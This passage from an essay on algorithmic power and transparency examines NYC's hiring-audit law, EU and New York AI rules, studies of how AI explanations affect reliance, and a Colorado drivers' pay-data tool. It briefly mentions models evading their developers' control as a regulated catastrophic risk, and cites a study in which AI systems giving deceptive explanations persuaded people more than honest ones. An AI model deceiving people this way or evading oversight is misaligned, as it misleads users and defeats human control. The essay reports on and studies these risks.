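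The AI Act goes further in Article 7, which lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list. When judging how serious a risk is, the Commission must consider "an imbalance of power" between the deployer and the people affected, including an imbalance in knowledge. This is close to premise 3, but the imbalance counts only as something that makes another risk, to health, safety or fundamental rights, more serious. The Commission can add uses only in areas already on the list, and it can't do so before December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*.

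According to one of the Act's recitals, police use of AI involves "a significant degree of power imbalance", and people may struggle to defend themselves if the systems are not "sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented". Better records would help a defendant like Eric Loomis challenge a score, but they would not change who had the power to sentence him.

Some researchers class opacity as a reliability problem rather than an ethical one. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarises a taxonomy by André Steimers and Moritz Schneider that puts transparency and explainability under reliability, alongside security and hardware, and puts fairness, privacy and human control under ethics. This classification suits an engineer looking for a fault better than it suits someone in OQ's position.

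The state laws address the opposite problem. New York counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a possible catastrophe, but has no category for a developer that controls its model completely and uses it to dominate others. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed, does list concentration of power as an example of a risk to consider. But it is not among the four risks that signatories must always assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

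Legislators have responded to power itself in other laws. Under a recital to the EU's data-protection law, consent should not count where there is a "clear imbalance" between a person and an organisation, because the person may not be free to refuse. The Platform Work Directive requires a company that controls its drivers to prove that they are not employees. Both rules change what the stronger party may do, regardless of what it discloses. The imaginary credit bureau director could satisfy nearly everything the frameworks require under transparency by publishing her formula, explaining every score and keeping perfect records, and still be free to change the formula the next morning.

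## Whether transparency gives power back

Disclosure would not weaken the imaginary credit bureau director, because nobody could make her respond to complaints. For disclosure to shift power, as premise 7 assumes, four conditions have to hold:

1. The information reaches the people affected, or somebody acting for them.
2. They can understand it.
3. They can act on it, for instance by appealing or going elsewhere.
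4. The organisation has to respond.

SCHUFA's new score meets the first two fairly well, since a consumer can look up the points and add them. But if she thinks a newly settled default should lower her score by less than 164 points, she can do little about it, because SCHUFA does not have to consider her objection.

Suppose a company wrongly rejects 1,000 people, and half of those remaining drop out at each of four steps. Then 500 get the information, 250 understand it, 125 can act on it and about 62 get a response. If the company's explanations were clear enough that everyone who got the information understood it, 125 people would get a response and 875 would still get none.

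A person can rely on others to meet some of the conditions. A union can gather information that no single driver has, and a regulator can demand an answer that a company would refuse to give a customer.

### Seeing a system without governing it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the idea that people who can see inside a system can hold it to account. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which concern power. Exposure works only on organisations that somebody can embarrass or punish. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have survived much bad publicity because people can hardly get their data back. A company can also bury the important facts in a mass of documents. Disclosure often relies on individuals to find the information, study it and make a sensible choice, as if they were shopping.

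Ananny and Crawford also argue that an AI system includes the people and institutions around the software, so reading the code is not enough. EVAAS scores, for example, were dangerous to Houston's teachers largely because the school district used them to decide whom to dismiss.

This is a convincing case against relying on disclosure alone, but people often have to see a problem before they can act on it. Cen and colleagues found that when courts forced companies to open their systems, clear flaws often came to light and led to settlements. Kim and colleagues describe accountability as a relationship in which people can demand justification, challenge it and bring about reform, and none of that can start until somebody gives an account.

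People can sometimes gain protection from an opaque system without learning how it works. The Houston judge never ordered SAS to reveal its formula for scoring teachers, but the school district still agreed, in a settlement, not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test. A minimum wage also protects a driver who doesn't know how the platform sets her pay.

### What New York City employers must publish

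New York City has run the best-documented test of premise 7. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city about the planned use and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law took practical effect in July 2023.

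The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives Black applicants an "impact ratio" of 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although doing so might break other discrimination laws.

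An impact ratio does not measure mistakes either. Suppose a hiring tool produced the same figures as Lender 2, the lender that was stricter with group B. It would accept 415 of 500 people in group A and 345 of 500 in group B. The ratio of 0.83 would satisfy the four-fifths rule, even though the tool would reject 15 percent of the suitable people in group B and only 2.5 percent of those in group A.

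A candidate who dislikes what she reads can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance if she has a disability. Even if every employer complied, most candidates could only decide not to apply.

### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites and job listings as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

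A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, so two employers could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has one the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. Some employers may also have sent notices only to applicants, and the students would not have seen these because they did not apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

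One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but did not use them for jobs in New York City because of the law. The students could not have found this change in behaviour by counting audits.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because a rejected applicant could use them in a lawsuit. Daily fines for not publishing could total at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market score below that, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it.

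A larger collection of audits makes the tools look worse. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 they found covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, and 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, since each audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough for it to count.

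The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50 percent of the group with the highest selection rate, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be about 1.27.

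Gerchick and colleagues repeated this kind of calculation for the real audits. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. This case is unlikely because it assigns everyone with missing data to a single group. When the researchers assumed these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, 28 percent of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real results. At least one auditor used scores from a random number generator, so the audit measured nothing about the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their software, so an auditor they hire may never see the vendor's training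 data.

### An agency that found one problem

Enforcement of Local Law 144 depends largely on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's account of the audit, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

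The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents, so more disclosure would not have closed this gap. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

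The department may now do better. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes its larger budget and staff, its new research division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. But the city still relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, a weakness that state auditors criticised this year, according to City & State (2026).

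### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether explanations meet the second condition, using a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw how much weight it gave each feature, such as the number of bathrooms.

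People who could see how a simple model worked understood it well enough to predict its output better than people who couldn't. But seeing how it worked also made them worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as when it mispriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspect the extra numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was.

Explanations from chat assistants can also mislead people by making them rely more on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with an assistant's help. When the assistant explained its answer, people relied on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the assistant gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

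Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 judgements of news headlines from 589 people. An AI system that wrongly called a headline true or false changed people's beliefs more if it also gave a deceptive explanation. These explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, but they were less persuasive when their logic was visibly faulty.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI system that sometimes gave the wrong exit. People accepted fewer wrong answers if the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. They also accepted fewer when a correct answer earned them more money.

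This suggests that a lender should tell a rejected applicant which debts it counted, because she can see within seconds if one isn't hers. A description of how the model combines 200 factors gives her nothing comparable to check. She also has more at stake than the people paid to solve mazes in these experiments, so she may examine an explanation more carefully than they did. The results are more worrying for the loan officer who is supposed to review the software's recommendation, because he may have dozens of files to get through and little reason to doubt a plausible explanation.

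### Drivers who collected their own pay data

A union in Colorado had some success by collecting information itself. In 2023 it lost a campaign for a law to make ride-hailing companies more open. Some of its organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal figures. The union had mostly screenshots and drivers' stories, which companies could dismiss as unusual cases.

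In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe the tool they built with the union. The organisers were first interested in misleading bonus offers, but these disappear from the screen after 15 to 30 seconds, and drivers would have had to record them while driving. The group settled instead on the take rate, which is the company's share of the fare. Drivers shared their trip histories through a web app, and FairFare combined them. Over 18 months it gathered more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers.

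Colorado passed the law in 2024. Organisers told the researchers that FairFare had influenced its wording and helped it pass. The organisers were not neutral, and the bill might have passed anyway. Still, the case shows how a group can meet conditions that its members could not meet alone. A driver with a spreadsheet could show that she had been paid badly last week, but the union could describe a pattern to lawmakers.

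The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) requires rideshare companies to show both the passenger and the driver what the passenger paid and what the driver received, according to OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements*. *INFO #23B* (2025), guidance from the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, says companies must give a driver the figures for a finished trip when the driver becomes available for work again. The law also required companies to write a policy on suspending and removing drivers and, from June 2025, to follow the law's rules on both. The state set aside $164,741 for the first year, according to the General Assembly's cost estimate.

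Disclosure costs little, but nobody seems to have measured whether the law raised drivers' pay. A driver who learns that Uber kept 40 percent of a fare still needs a better offer or some way to bargain. She may have a better offer. KUNC's *New Colorado rideshare safety provisions go into effect this month* (2026) reports that a driver-owned company launched in 2024 now has 1,500 drivers and guarantees them 80 percent of the fare.

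Legislators have been less willing to set the companies' share themselves. The Sum & Substance's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* reports that they resisted a proposal on drivers' fares. The driver-owned company's treasurer estimated that the proposal would bring Colorado drivers another $22 million a year. Uber and Lyft called the proposed calculations unworkable. An Uber executive said the company already loses money on about a quarter of its Colorado rides, mostly short, cheap ones, so forcing it to pay drivers more could lead to fewer trips.

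### When publicity changes a company's behaviour

Disclosure has had measurable effects elsewhere. In 2006 Denmark passed a law requiring many companies to report men's and women's pay separately. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between men's and women's pay shrank by two percentage points, or 13 percent of its earlier size. The gap shrank mainly because men's pay grew more slowly, so women did not gain much more money.

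Publicity can also improve a product. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying people's sex from photographs. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test and added two companies that the first study had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, the group for which the software had done worst.

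| Company | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved a great deal, and the other two did worse than any of them. The researchers had not chosen the companies at random, so other differences may explain part of these results, but publicity probably helped. The companies wanted to protect their reputations, so the women in the photographs did not have to read or do anything. But the women gained no say in where anyone used the software, or whether anyone should use it on them.

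### How transparency can hurt the weaker side

Disclosure can give people more work without giving them more power. If Derek Mobley had spent 30 minutes looking for an audit before each of his 100 or so applications, the search would have taken about 50 hours and probably turned up very few audits. Wright and colleagues cite research on a similar approach to online privacy, where reading what companies disclose would take each person hundreds of hours a year. A company can then blame people for not reading what it published.

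A published audit can also make a poor system look respectable. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening was not influenced "by any biases", but the public version did not even give the number of applicants in each group. If a rejected applicant complains, the employer can show her such an audit, which may leave her in a weaker position than if none existed.

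Disclosure sometimes harms the people it is meant to help. Wright and colleagues cite one study in which employers' equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. In another study they cite, such statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal more about their background, which exposed them to more discrimination.

Open pay can weaken individual workers too. Suppose ten people each earn $20 an hour, and one asks for $22. If pay is secret, agreeing costs the employer $2 an hour. If everyone finds out and demands the same, it costs $20, so the employer has a good reason to refuse. Zoë Cullen and Bobby Pakzad-Hurson (2023) found that American state laws protecting workers' right to ask about colleagues' pay reduced wages by about 2 percent. The fall was smallest in occupations where individuals already had little bargaining power, so Uber drivers, who mostly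 accept or refuse what the app offers, would probably lose less from open pay.

These are strong objections to using disclosure as a substitute for other duties, but they are weaker as arguments for secrecy, since Mobley would not have been better off if employers had published nothing. Much of the burden would disappear if employers had to send their audits to the city and the city published them in one place, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. A job seeker could then look up an employer quickly, and journalists or unions could compare employers for her.

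### Other ways to shift power

Several other remedies act more directly on particular premises of the threat model.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals with deadlines | 5: people lose agency | Staff time |
| Independent audits with access | 2: builders and operators know far more | Expert fees and some risk of leaks |
| Collective data rights | 2, and through bargaining 3 | Workers' time and risks to their privacy |
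| Competition law | 4: control gathers in few hands | Years of litigation and perhaps some efficiency |
| Publicly owned computing | 4 | Large sums of public money |
| Limits on how companies use what they know | 3: the gap gives power | Some harmless or useful practices may become illegal |

An appeal can help even if the applicant never learns how the system works. Lender 2 refused 240 people, 70 of them wrongly. If all 240 appealed and each review took half an hour, the lender would spend 120 hours, or about 1.7 hours for each mistake it could correct. That much review time is reasonable for a mortgage but expensive for a €10-a-month phone contract like CK's.

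A deadline matters most when the organisation loses something by missing it. In the United States, a credit bureau usually has 30 days to investigate an entry that a consumer disputes, and must delete any disputed entry it cannot verify. Such a rule would have given OQ a quick answer about the entries she thought were wrong. But appeals help only the people who make them. When people in Michigan had to ask a court to clear their criminal records, 6.5 percent of those eligible had them cleared within five years.

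Audits can find mistakes that nobody appeals if the auditors have access and do not depend on the company. Cen and colleagues report that one New Jersey court was wary of the evidence for TrueAllele, the DNA program, because its developer had written six of the seven published studies supporting it. Employers in New York City choose and pay their own auditors, although an auditor may have no other financial interest in the employer or the vendor. A public agency could instead choose the auditor and charge the company. Companies would still worry about leaks. Cofone and Strandburg's staged disclosure would reduce that risk by giving the most sensitive details to only a few people.

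Collective data rights let workers do some of this themselves, as the 258 Uber drivers did when they pooled their records. Doing so takes an organisation with technical skills, and companies can obstruct the effort. Calacci and colleagues note that platforms failed to comply with some of the British group's requests and that the drivers had little legal recourse. The records also contain details of where and when drivers travelled, so Binns and colleagues removed names and had the group keep the raw files on a dedicated laptop in its office.

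Competition law can force a dominant company to share what it knows. The US government sued Google over its dominance in online search in October 2020, and in September 2025 a judge ordered the company to give qualified competitors some of its search data. The order took almost five years to get, which is a long time in AI. The remedy also mainly helps rivals and customers. It does less for someone assessed by a bank, who isn't a customer of the company that built the score.

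Publicly owned computers would let universities train and test models without asking a large company for access. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, cost about £225 million, roughly 2 percent of the high-end figure for what Anthropic agreed to pay xAI for one year of computing. Public computing on this scale can support independent research, including better audits, but it cannot compete with the leading developers. Isambard-AI also runs on Nvidia chips, so it does not reduce the concentration in chip supply.

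Governments can also forbid companies to exploit a knowledge gap. New York's City Council has passed a ban on personalised pricing, according to WilmerHale. A bill introduced in November 2026 would let the city act faster against a business that "unfairly takes advantage of the lack of knowledge" of a consumer. Under such rules, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, rather than the shopper, would have to work out how a store's software had set her price. To prove a violation, the department would need to obtain the company's records and have staff who could understand them.
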